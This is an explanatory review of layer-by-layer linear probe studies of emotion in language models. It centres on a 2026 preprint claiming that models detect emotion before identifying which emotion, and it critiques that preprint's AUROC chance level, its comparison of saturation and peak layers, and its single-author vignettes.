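# When coarse and fine concepts become readable in a language model's layers, and what that shows about processing stages

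## Layers, probes and the claim to be tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes the text through a dozen to a hundred or so layers, which all perform the same kind of arithmetic with different learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights can inspect the intermediate results, called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, train small classifiers on these activations to find out which properties of a text the activations predict, and from which layer on.

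A classifier can often tell emotional from neutral text using activations from the first third of a language model's layers, while a classifier for eight emotions does best on later layers. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026), a preprint on six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, infers from this pattern and some further experiments that the model first detects that a text is emotional and then identifies which emotion it is. The inference may be right, but it combines several claims that need different evidence. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of what a layer passes on and what a classifier's score measures.

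### What a layer passes on

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length: 2,048 of them in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in Keeman's study. Every token keeps a vector of its own through all the layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out in a form that shortens to

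$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $h_\ell$ is its vector after layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the vectors that the attention and MLP parts of layer $k$ add.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For a given token, each head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, forms a weighted sum of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the token's own vector. In the sentence "He still keeps her coat by the door", the vector at "door" initially represents only that word, and attention adds any information about the coat or about her.

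Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Something readable at layer 3 may therefore still be there at layer 20 even if no layer has used it. They also note that any two layers are directly connected through the stream, however many others lie between them. Layer 20 can therefore use the original word vectors directly, bypassing layers 1 to 19. So even though the layers run in a fixed order, a result that appears late need not depend on one that appeared earlier.

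Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total. Layer 4 is at depth 0.25 in a 16-layer model and at about 0.10 in a 42-layer one.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the instrument for image networks. For a language model, the researcher runs labelled texts through it, saves the activations at layer $\ell$, and fits a linear classifier to them:

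$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

For each label, the matrix $W_\ell$ has one row of weights and $b_\ell$ has one number. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$; the model stays frozen. Each layer gets its own probe, trained from scratch. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points, which measure the network without changing it.

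Each layer produces one vector per token, so the researcher must also choose which vectors to probe. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), a study of personality labels, uses the last token's vector, while *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) averages over all tokens. The choice affects how to interpret probe accuracy in early layers. An average includes information from every word from the start. But if every prompt ends in the same colon and the probe uses only the colon's vector, that vector is the same for all texts before the first attention layer, apart from any position information, so the probe can only score at chance. Part of the later rise in accuracy then comes from attention adding information about the other words to the colon's vector.

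Alain and Bengio stress that no layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked. In a language model, this holds for a layer's tokens taken together. Layers change how easily a linear classifier can use the information. To illustrate the difference, Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion next to a hexadecimal dump. The dump contains more information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph. A rising curve of probe scores therefore shows that a label is becoming easier to read, not that it is entering the network.

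A probe that predicts eight labels from a vector of 2,048 numbers has 16,392 adjustable values, and the researcher may have a hundred texts to fit them on. The probe can therefore fit almost any labelling of those texts, even a random one, so the only score that counts is the one on held-out examples, which are texts not used in the fitting. A label is decodable at a layer if a probe predicts it there on held-out examples, whether or not the model uses the information.

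### Accuracy, AUROC and chance

Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly. When the labels are equally frequent, chance accuracy is one divided by the number of labels, which is 50% for a binary task such as emotional versus neutral and 12.5% for a multi-class task with eight emotions. When the frequencies are unequal, a rule that always chooses the most common label scores higher than this. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes a test set with 1% positive examples, on which a rule that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate.

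AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the final yes or no and looks at the ranking. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. With $P$ positives and $N$ negatives,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{P N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[\mathbb{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(s_i = s_j)\right]$$

where $i$ runs over the positives, $j$ over the negatives, $s$ is the probe's score, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a probe gives two emotional texts 0.45 and 0.40 and two neutral texts 0.30 and 0.10. All four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, however, the same probe labels every text neutral, for an accuracy of 50%. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the mix of labels.

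The usual way to extend AUROC to several labels is the one-versus-rest average, an option in the *roc_auc_score* function of the Python library scikit-learn. It computes an AUROC for each of the eight emotions, treating that emotion as positive and the other seven together as negative, and averages the results. An alternative averages comparisons between pairs of emotions. *Learning with Multiclass AUC* (2021) includes a theorem that the two averages are equal when all labels are equally frequent.

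Each of the eight AUROCs has a chance level of 0.5, and so does their average. Keeman gives 12.5% as the chance baseline for eight-emotion AUROC, but that is the chance level for accuracy. The error matters because AUROC is lenient when there are many labels, and a probe can get a respectable eight-way score from a two-way distinction alone. If four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions are equally frequent, a probe that separates the two groups perfectly but scores at random within each has an accuracy of 25% and a one-versus-rest AUROC of 0.79. Examples of a given emotion outrank those of the four emotions in the other group every time and those of the other three in its own group half the time, which gives $(4 + 1.5)/7 \approx 0.79$.

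### Reading a saturation layer and a peak layer off a table

The scores below are invented, for a model with eight layers.

| Layer | Depth | AUROC, emotional vs neutral | AUROC, eight emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
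| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The saturation layer is the first layer at which a probe's score reaches its ceiling, which is layer 3 for emotional versus neutral. The peak layer is the layer with the highest score, which is layer 6 for the eight emotions. On this reading, the coarse label comes three layers before the fine one.

But this compares a saturation layer with a peak layer, which are different statistics. The eight-emotion probe never reaches 1.00, so strictly it has no saturation layer, and the emotional–neutral probe has no single peak because six layers tie. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a real example of such a tie. The peak for one Llama model was at block 14 on a set of natural questions and at block 28 on synthetic ones, but several late blocks scored 1.000 on the synthetic questions, so the choice among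 them was arbitrary.

Applying one rule to both columns is fairer. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) uses the first layer that achieves 90% of the total gain over layer 1. By that rule, the threshold for emotional versus neutral is 0.99, reached at layer 3, and the threshold for the eight emotions is 0.93, reached at layer 5. The gap shrinks to two layers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* counts a label as readable from the first layer where accuracy is at least 0.6. Applying that cut-off to the AUROCs above puts both labels at layer 1, with no gap.

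Noise can also change which layer has the peak. Layers 5, 6 and 7 differ by a hundredth in the last column, so the peak could fall on any of them with another sample of texts. For one label in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the layers within one standard deviation of the peak spanned nearly the whole network, and the paper draws no conclusion about depth from that peak. We also can't learn the order from very easy tasks. In one condition of *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), the AUROC was close to 1 at every layer of two small models.

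### The claim in three steps

The idea that a model goes from "emotional" to "which emotion" contains three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The coarse label is decodable at an earlier layer than the fine label.
2. The model computes the coarse label earlier.
3. Later layers build the fine label out of the coarse one.

Probe scores can settle the claim about decodability if they come from held-out texts, if the same rule determines the layer at which the coarse and fine labels each become readable, and if the gap between those layers persists in a different sample. The result applies only to the case tested. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a statement about what a network represents linearly is well defined only for a given model, place in the network, definition of the feature, and dataset.

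Many probe studies infer, with little discussion, that a model computes a label at the layer where a probe can decode it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), on how a model adds numbers, takes near-perfect probe accuracy at a layer as a sign that the model has formed the representation there, and treats the order of such layers as the order of processing. This may be reasonable for sums, because the question doesn't contain the digits of the result, but the words of an emotional text often reveal its label. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe recovers a token's identity very well in the earliest layers. Where the label follows from the words, a probe can therefore decode it before the model has done anything to compute it. In 12 of 24 cases in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large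 Language Models* (2026), the probe at the first layer to show the signal did not beat a classifier that used only word statistics. To show that a model computes a label early, a researcher needs control experiments in which word counts, or a network with untrained weights, do clearly worse than the early layer. The comparison with the fine label must also account for the fact that a probe may need more examples, or a cleaner signal, to distinguish eight categories than two.

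Even a sound result on timing would leave the third claim open. The model might derive "emotional" and "angry" separately from the same words, with "angry" simply taking longer, and the direct connections between distant layers make that quite possible. Or a single signal may sharpen gradually, becoming clear enough to distinguish two labels at layer 3 and eight at layer 6. To test whether the model instead builds the fine concept from the coarse one, a researcher has to remove or swap the coarse signal in the early layers and check whether the fine label goes wrong in later layers. If it does, and comparable damage elsewhere in the early layers does not have the same effect, the early layers form a processing stage in the full sense, a range of layers doing a distinct job whose result later layers need.

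### What "coarse" can mean

The word "coarse" covers three different contrasts, and emotional versus neutral differs from the eight emotions in all of them.

A coarse concept can be one with fewer labels. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by successive refinement. Its probes recover the part of speech about 60% of the time and the exact word about 15% of the time. The word task has some 3,400 labels, and a third of its test items have labels absent from the probe's training data, so the paper relies only on the order of the two results, not on the size of the gap.

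It can also mean a higher level in one hierarchy, as "animal" is above "mammal". In this sense the fine label determines the coarse one, since every angry text is an emotional text. The third claim is meaningful only in this sense, because going from coarse to fine then means moving down a branch of the hierarchy.

"Coarse" can also mean easier to distinguish, regardless of the number of labels. Eight languages, for example, are easier to tell apart than sincere and sarcastic praise. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which the number of labels stayed the same, using a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes scored 62 to 75% when sorting the pieces into black and white, and 99% when sorting them into "mine" and "yours". Often, though, distinctions with more labels are also harder. Genre probes in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) reach an F1 score (a measure that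 combines precision and recall) of 0.98 on one dataset and 0.71 on another. The paper points to the larger number of genres in the second dataset and suggests that they may also be more alike.

Keeman expects the order he finds because the simpler computation should emerge first. That argument is about ease, but his conclusion, that the model detects emotion and then categorises it, depends on a hierarchy between coarse and fine concepts. Comparing the emotional/neutral distinction with the anger/disgust distinction would at least keep the number of labels at two in both cases.

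## The probe results for emotional versus neutral and for eight emotions

Most texts used to study emotion in language models name the emotion. A probe that separates "I am furious" from a neutral sentence may be detecting a sign of anger in the activations, or only the word "furious". Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote stories that convey an emotion without naming it, and compared probes on these stories with probes on ordinary emotional texts. That comparison led him to claim that models first detect emotion and then identify it.

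### The texts

One set has 80 texts with emotion words, taken from crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,800 short event descriptions whose writers reported their own emotions. The other has 96 third-person stories, which Keeman calls clinical vignettes. They cover the eight emotions of Plutchik's wheel, a common scheme in psychology: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion has three topics, with four vignettes per topic. For grief, the topics are bereavement, a destroyed career and the end of a relationship. Another 96 texts serve as neutral controls, one for each vignette.

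*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), a larger collection that includes the original 96 vignettes, prints a rage vignette beside its control. In the rage vignette, a man has thrown papers across the floor. His daughter's college fund is empty, and his brother's signature is on the withdrawal form. The brother made six withdrawals in nine months, each just small enough to go unreported, and made the last one in the week he advised the man to save more for her. The man picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the control, the man has sorted the papers on a table. The fund has grown by 4%, the brother only co-signed the account, and the six transactions are automatic deposits. The man picks up his phone to check the account online, then puts it aside and enters the figures in a spreadsheet. The two texts are 82 and 81 words long.

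Neither version contains a word for anger, so a probe that separates them can't be relying on one. They do differ in other words, such as "thrown" and "withdrawal" in the vignette and "sorted" and "deposits" in the control, and in how much is at stake for the man. Keeman's rule for controls is to keep the characters, objects and setting and remove whatever makes the situation matter, such as a threat, a loss or a betrayal. A probe trained on these pairs might therefore be detecting high stakes rather than emotion, though the two usually go together.

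### What the probes read

Keeman used six models, the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The base versions are trained only to predict text, and the instruct versions are trained further to follow instructions.

The prompt format and probing method come from Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. The prompt gives the model some solved examples and a text, then ends with "Answer:", so the next word should be the name of an emotion. Keeman reads the activations at that last colon. Tak and colleagues chose the last token because it directly influences the next word the model produces, and they expected the emotion signal to be strongest there.

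At the colon, information about the story can only come through attention. If a probe scores well at layer 3 or 4, attention has by then copied over something that differs between emotional and neutral stories, though the difference might be as simple as which words occurred. The prompt asks for an emotion and shows examples labelled "joy" and "sadness", so the results apply to a model that is about to name an emotion. It's an open question whether the same signal appears at the same layer when the model summarizes or translates the story.

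Keeman scores the probes by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the texts into five parts and tests each part with a probe fitted on the other four. For emotional versus neutral, each part has about 19 texts of each kind, so the probe has about 370 emotional-neutral pairs to rank. For the eight emotions, each part has only about 19 texts in total, two or three per emotion, so a single misordered pair lowers an emotion's AUROC in that part by 0.02 to 0.03. Tak and colleagues, by comparison, had at least 2,700 texts per model.

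The small number of topics is another problem. If the five parts are random, a held-out vignette about bereavement usually has two or three others about bereavement among the training texts, so the probe could detect the topic instead of the grief. Keeman acknowledges in the follow-up that emotion and topic can't be cleanly separated with only three topics, and uses six there. In the original study, he tested whether vignettes of one emotion have similar activations across topics. None of the 48 tests (eight emotions in six models) found a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. But he estimates that the tests had only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting differences as small as most of those he observed, so they are weak evidence either way.

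### The scores

The table gives the results for the residual stream. The two emotional-versus-neutral columns and the last column are for texts without emotion words.

| Model | Emotional vs neutral, AUROC | Saturation layer (depth) | Eight emotions, with emotion words | Eight emotions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 1.000 | 4 of 16 (0.25) | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 1.000 | 6 of 16 (0.38) | 1.000 | 0.954 |
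| Llama-3-8B instruct | 1.000 | 3 of 32 (0.09) | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 1.000 | 4 of 32 (0.13) | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 1.000 | 4 of 42 (0.10) | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 1.000 | 5 of 42 (0.12) | 1.000 | 0.989 |

The scores for eight emotions are from each model's peak layer. The study also gives Gemma-2-9B instruct's score for emotional versus neutral as 0.999, a difference of one or two misordered pairs.

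In all six models, probes perfectly separate emotional and neutral stories from an early layer on, even though the stories contain no emotion words. This is the study's most solid probe result, and it rules out the idea that emotion probes work only because the texts contain words like "devastated". Keeman also ran the two-way probe on 24 vivid but neutral texts to check that it was not just responding to rich description.

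The eight emotions are perfectly or almost perfectly separable when the texts name them, and slightly less so when they don't. Keeman concludes that one mechanism, "affect reception", detects emotionally significant content and another, "emotion categorization", assigns a particular emotion. He holds that only the second depends partly on emotion words. These names describe processes in the model, but the table reports how well a linear classifier can recover two sets of labels. Removing the emotion words could also make detection somewhat harder without lowering the two-way probe's score of 1.000, because the probe could still get every pair right.

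The missing words also may not have caused the drop in the last column. The texts with emotion words are many people's accounts of things that happened to them, while the texts without are third-person stories by a single psychologist, who chose different situations. Adding one emotion word to each vignette and running the probes again would isolate the effect of the words and take little work.

The eight-emotion scores look a little less impressive against the correct chance level of 0.5 than against Keeman's 12.5%. The lowest score, 0.933, falls short of perfect by 13% of the distance between chance and perfect, compared with 8% if chance were 0.125. The scores for emotional versus neutral are perfect, so the correction widens the contrast that interests Keeman. However, an AUROC above 0.9 is weak evidence that the probes name the correct emotion. A probe can rank the grief stories above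 nearly all the others on its grief score, while many of those grief stories still score higher for terror. Accuracies for the same probes would show how often that happens.

The statistics are also less exact than they look. The 95% confidence interval for Llama-3-8B base runs from 0.972 to 1.003, although AUROC cannot exceed 1. The formula evidently ignores this limit, which matters for scores so close to it. Keeman reports a significant difference between the two sets of texts in 12 of 18 comparisons, counting separate probes on the outputs of the attention and MLP parts. The tests probably compare scores from the five parts of the data. If so, they would treat these scores as independent, even though any two of the probes that produced them share most of their training texts. The drop for the 1B models is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but a drop of one or two points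 in the bigger models might not be.

### Moving a probe from one set to the other

Keeman also trained eight-emotion probes on one set of texts and tested them on the other. If a model represents grief the same way whether or not the text names it, a probe trained on one set should also work on the other.

Probes transfer fairly well between texts with emotion words and vignettes without them. Probes trained on the texts with emotion words score between 0.809 and 0.943 on the vignettes, and probes trained on the vignettes score between 0.924 and 0.961 on the texts with emotion words. Emotion vocabulary can't easily explain these results, because the vignettes contain no emotion words for a probe to pick up in training.

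A probe that could only tell pleasant from unpleasant emotions would reach an AUROC of 0.79, as calculated earlier. In Llama-3.2-1B instruct, the probe trained on emotion words has the lowest score on the vignettes, 0.809, so little more than valence may carry over from the words to the vignettes in that model. In the larger models, the probes score 0.92 or above, so finer distinctions must carry over too.

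In every model, probes trained on vignettes transfer better than those trained on texts with emotion words. Keeman takes this to mean that texts without emotion words yield a purer emotion signal, which includes what the words provide. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that texts with emotion words are easier to classify, so any reasonable probe does better when tested on them. To allow for this, one can compare each transferred probe with a probe trained and tested on the target set. For Llama-3-8B instruct, the transferred probe scores 0.056 lower on the vignettes (0.925 against 0.981) and 0.050 lower on the texts with emotion words (0.950 against 1.000). With this comparison, the advantage of the vignette-trained probes shrinks from 1.5–3.5 points to 0.4–2.2 across the four larger models. In the two 1B models it shrinks from about 11 points to 5 or 6, so the easier texts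 don't explain all of it there.

Differences of a point or two are no larger than discrepancies within the study. For Llama-3-8B instruct, one table gives the transfer score from emotion words to vignettes as 0.925 and another gives it as 0.904, with no explanation.

Keeman also measured how the activations cluster, using silhouette scores, which compare how close each item is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. In four of the six models, texts cluster more by which set they come from than by emotion, so emotion is not the most prominent feature of those activations, at least at the peak layers where he measured them. A linear probe can ignore the difference between the sets if it finds a direction that separates the emotions in both, which is presumably why transfer works as well as it does.

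### A saturation layer against a peak layer

Keeman's argument about order rests on two depths. The two-way probe reaches its ceiling between 9 and 38% of depth, while the eight-emotion probe scores highest between 52 and 100% of depth on the texts with emotion words. Like the invented table earlier, this compares where one probe reaches its ceiling with where another scores highest, and the mismatch seriously weakens the argument.

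With emotion words, all the eight-emotion probes reach 0.999 or 1.000. Scores this close to the ceiling can easily stay there over many layers, which makes the choice of a peak layer arbitrary. That would explain why the peaks range from 52 to 100% of depth. The peaks are therefore poor evidence of where the eight emotions become readable, which could be well before the peak layer. Keeman infers a second sequence from such peaks, with attention outputs peaking at 43 to 75% of depth and MLP outputs at 43 to 97%, and suggests that attention gathers the emotional information before the MLPs process it. This is weak evidence for a sequence, because the two ranges start at the same depth and overlap for most of their length.

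On the vignettes, the eight-emotion probe never reaches 1.000, so strictly it has no saturation layer. One rule that would work for both probes is to take the first layer where a probe has covered 95% of the distance from chance to its own best score. In Llama-3.2-1B instruct, that would be the first layer above 0.975 for emotional versus neutral and the first above 0.911 for the eight emotions.

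Keeman doesn't report a saturation layer for the eight emotions under any rule. He plots the eight-emotion curves for all six models and shades the zone where the two-way probe saturates, but he doesn't give the values for each layer. Measuring the gap between the two probes' saturation layers by the same rule would therefore require the result files he released with his code. This would be worth an afternoon's work, because much depends on which of the two labels becomes readable first.

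The coarse label may well come first on a fair comparison too, at least in the smallest model. Tak and colleagues found that the accuracy of their emotion probes in Llama 3.2 1B stopped rising noticeably at layer 10 of 16, and Keeman's two-way probe saturates at layer 4 in the instruct version of that model. Their texts, labels and measure differ from his, so this is only a hint. If it is right, the gap in that model is about six layers. In the 8B and 9B models, where the eight-emotion scores on the vignettes are within two points of perfect, the gap could be much smaller than the distance between a saturation layer and a peak.

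If saturation for the two-way probe means 1.000 to three decimals, one pair in the wrong order is enough to delay it, so a single awkward vignette could shift the saturation layer by several layers. A cut-off of 0.99 would be less sensitive to single vignettes and might put the saturation layer earlier.

The layer numbers may also be off by one. Keeman reports scores for the vivid neutral texts at layer 0 of Llama-3.2-1B instruct. He describes this layer as the token embeddings, the vectors before any layer has acted on them. The scores differ between texts, but the colon's embedding should be the same in every text, because Llama models add position information only within attention. Either layer 0 is really the output of the first layer, and saturation comes one layer later than the table shows, or the probe was reading something other than the colon. An error of one layer is 6% of the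 depth of a 16-layer model, which is tolerable if the gap is six layers but less so if a fair comparison leaves a gap of two.

### What changes with model size

The eight-emotion score on the vignettes rises from 0.933 and 0.954 in the 1B models to between 0.981 and 0.989 in the larger ones. Keeman concludes that bigger models depend less on emotion words, citing three measures that improve with size.

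Two of the three measures, the drop from texts with emotion words to texts without them and the gap between the two-way and eight-way scores on the vignettes, are nearly equal. The reference score is about 1.000 in both cases, so both measure how far the eight-way score on the vignettes falls short of perfect. For Llama-3.2-1B instruct, they are 6.6 and 6.7 points. The transfer score is a separate measure, and it does improve, from 0.81–0.85 to 0.92–0.94.

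The trend also depends on a single small model in two versions. The 8B and 9B models are close in size and score, so the trend effectively compares only two sizes. Larger models also have longer vectors, which give a linear probe more dimensions to use whether or not the model handles emotions more abstractly. The size effect is plausible, but several models from one family, between 1 and 8 billion parameters, would test it much better. Base versions score slightly higher than instruct versions in all three pairs, but the confidence intervals overlap.

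Keeman gives the saturation point of the two-way probe as a share of depth, which ranges from 9 to 38%. The probe saturates at layers 3 to 6 in every model, whether the model has 16 layers or 42, so the range arises mostly from dividing similar numbers by different totals. In these six models, saturation doesn't move to later layers as the network gets deeper, though it should if detection were a stage that took up a fixed share of the network. A few rounds of attention seem to be enough to bring the distinction to the colon. That would fit a simple signal collected from the words of the story at least as well as it fits a specialized mechanism for detecting emotion.

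### One author, and no human readers

Keeman wrote all the vignettes, and no panel of other people checked which emotion they convey, which he lists as a limitation. In his defence, he mentions that a sentiment tool based on word lists could not detect the emotions, that the two-way probes separate the vignettes from their controls almost perfectly, that he varied the topics, and that the texts are public. But the probe results show only that his emotional stories differ systematically from his neutral ones, and his eight groups from one another. They don't show whether a reader would call a given story "vigilance" or "terror", and the claim that a model identifies the emotion depends on readers agreeing with his labels.

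The labels have had only one outside check so far, and it mostly failed to support them. In the follow-up, Keeman ran an existing emotion classifier, trained on Reddit comments, on 192 vignettes. On average it gave the vignettes a probability of 0.439 of being emotional and their controls 0.236. It picked the intended emotion in 5.2% of cases, against 82.5% on texts with emotion words, and for most of the eight emotions it tended towards disgust. Keeman regards this as the same pattern again, in which a system detects emotion but not which emotion it is. But the classifier has seven categories for eight emotions, so it can't match the labels one to one, and it scored below its chance level of 14.3%, which points to a systematic mismatch. The probes, by contrast, recover the eight groups from the models' activations quite well, most likely because they were trained on Keeman's vignettes and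 the classifier was not.

The follow-up doubles the number of vignettes and adds milder ones, but one author still wrote them all, in English and in the third person. A version with several clinicians is only planned.

Keeman also notes that his largest model has 9 billion parameters, and that larger ones may behave differently. His research lab, Keido Labs, lists an ongoing study intended to show that detection and categorization occupy perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Such a result would need a careful baseline, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

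## Other layer-by-layer probe studies, in emotion and beyond

Keeman's comparison of depths uses one set of 96 stories. Other researchers have probed emotion layer by layer with thousands of texts, sometimes in the same Llama models. Most of them trained probes only on a multi-class label, so their results show how early a fine label becomes readable, but not whether a coarse one becomes readable first. The depths they report range from the first layer to well past the middle, and much of that spread comes from differences in the texts and in which token was probed. One study probed both a two-way and a six-way label and found the opposite order to Keeman's, but it used different texts for the two labels.

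### Emotion categories in the middle layers

Tak and colleagues, whose prompt Keeman adopted, probed ten models from five families on texts with 13 possible emotion labels. In Llama 3.2 1B, probe accuracy rises through the early layers and levels off at layer 10 of 16. The other nine models also level off around the middle, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one model.

However, Tak and colleagues kept only the texts for which the model's answer matched the emotion the writer had reported. People often disagree about the emotion in a text, and the researchers wanted cases the model handles reliably. The label is therefore always the word the model is about to produce. A probe at the last token can succeed by detecting that word, so part of the probe's improvement in the middle layers may come from the model forming its answer rather than from the emotion in the text becoming easier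 to read.

Texts that the model gets wrong can separate these two explanations, because the true emotion and the model's answer differ only for those texts. Choi and Weber (2026) kept such texts in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. Their activations lie between the two emotions, slightly closer to the true one in early layers and slightly closer to the model's answer in late layers. This fits a gradual shift from representing the text's content to representing the coming answer.

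Tak and colleagues also recorded the three tokens that each attention head in Llama 3.2 1B attends to most from the last token. In the early layers, these are mostly tokens that matter for syntax. They first include emotionally important words at layer 9. Yet Keeman's two-way probe reaches its ceiling at layer 4 of the same model, with the same prompt format. Both findings can be right, because a head can pass on information from tokens outside its top three, and other tokens, such as the full stop at the end of a story, can collect information before the last token does. But if strong attention to emotional words only starts at layer 9, the information that has reached the last token by layer 4 is probably cruder than what arrives later. This supports Keeman's order only indirectly, but it is about the strongest support these studies offer.

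*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) used far more text, about 400,000 short Reddit-style posts with seven labels (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral). Its probes are small two-layer neural networks, which can also pick up patterns that linear probes would miss. The study measured accuracy at five depths, and chance accuracy is 14.3%.

| Depth | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
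|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.25 | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 0.50 | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 0.75 | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| 1.00 | 78.8% | 76.7% |

Zhang and Zhong emphasize that accuracy peaks before the final layer, but the second row is more relevant to the order of coarse and fine labels. At a quarter of depth, the Llama probe's accuracy has risen 94% of the way from chance to its peak, and the Qwen probe's 75%. Keeman's two-way probes reach their ceiling between 9 and 38% of depth, so a seven-way label can be mostly readable in the same part of the network. Zhang and Zhong measured nothing between the input and a quarter of depth, so we can't tell from their accuracies whether the two-way label was readable even earlier.

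The way the dataset was made may inflate the probe scores. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the original posts, rewrote neutral ones to add an emotion, and wrote others from scratch. By the paper's counts, it wrote or rewrote 52% of the emotional posts but only 18% of the neutral ones, and 77% of the fear posts but only 39% of the joy posts. A probe can therefore gain some accuracy by detecting the style of machine-written text. Zhang and Zhong also mention a risk of circularity, since Qwen models both made the data and were tested on it.

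### How much the word vectors already contain

The probes in the table are at chance at depth 0. Zhang and Zhong explain that the input vectors contain no information from the rest of the sequence. This is true of the vector they read, because it belongs to the last token of a chat template and, like Keeman's colon, starts out the same for every text. The input as a whole may still contain information about the emotion label.

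Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, instead averaged the vectors of all tokens and got a very different result at the input. They ran 4,000 descriptions of situations from a public collection, 400 for each of ten emotions, through the instruct version of Llama 3.2 3B. They chose the best layer by cross-validation on 80% of the texts and tested its probe once on the remaining 20%, so a lucky test score could not affect the choice of layer.

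| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out texts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Linear probe on the averaged input vectors | 54.5% |
| Weighted word counts, without the model | 54.6% |
| Linear probe at layer 11 of 28 | 63.6% |

The probe on the input vectors only matches the lexical baseline, because averaging the word vectors before any layer has processed them gives it roughly the information in a word count. Eleven layers of processing then add nine percentage points. With 800 test texts, the standard error of each accuracy is a little under two points, so the gain is real, but the input vectors already account for 83% of the rise from chance to peak accuracy. For texts like these, the layer at which emotion becomes readable depends mainly on whether the researcher reads all the tokens or only the last one.

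Accuracy is similar from layer 8 to layer 17, or 29 to 61% of depth, so the peak at layer 11 has no special significance. A second measure, which compares the spread between emotions with the spread within each emotion, peaks at layer 13. Both measures peak in the middle layers, as Tak and colleagues also found. Bollepally and colleagues didn't select texts by the model's answer, so the answer the model is about to give can't fully explain the peak that Tak and colleagues found.

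### The opposite order, on different texts

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) probed the instruct versions of Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters for both a two-way and a six-way label. The two-way label is positive or negative, on three collections of film reviews. The six-way label is joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise, on a separate collection of short texts. They trained twelve kinds of linear and nonlinear classifier at every layer. These are the best results for classifiers applied to the last token.

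| Model | Positive vs negative: best layer | Accuracy | Six emotions: best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 16 layers | 8 | 88–94% | 7 | 68% |
| 3B, 28 layers | 13 | 89–95% | 4 | 69% |
| 8B, 32 layers | 11–14 | 92–95% | 4 | 69% |

In the two larger models, the fine label peaks well before the coarse one. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that positive and negative sentiment is easiest to detect in the middle layers and emotions in the early ones. (They number the layers from 0, so their layer 4 is the fifth. Their version of the 8B model cut off at "layer 0" still has 743 million parameters, about the size of the word vectors plus one full layer.)

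This is only weak evidence against Keeman's order, because it compares two peaks and so has the same weakness as his comparison of a ceiling with a peak. When the classifier uses a combination of all tokens in the 8B model, its accuracy on one review collection is 96.05% at layer 3 and 95.99% at layer 14, a difference of one review out of 1,821. In a second collection, layers 4 and 16 differ by two reviews out of 7,000. Polarity is thus almost fully readable in the early layers too, and the position of its peak is largely due to chance, so these results don't show that the six emotions become readable before polarity does.

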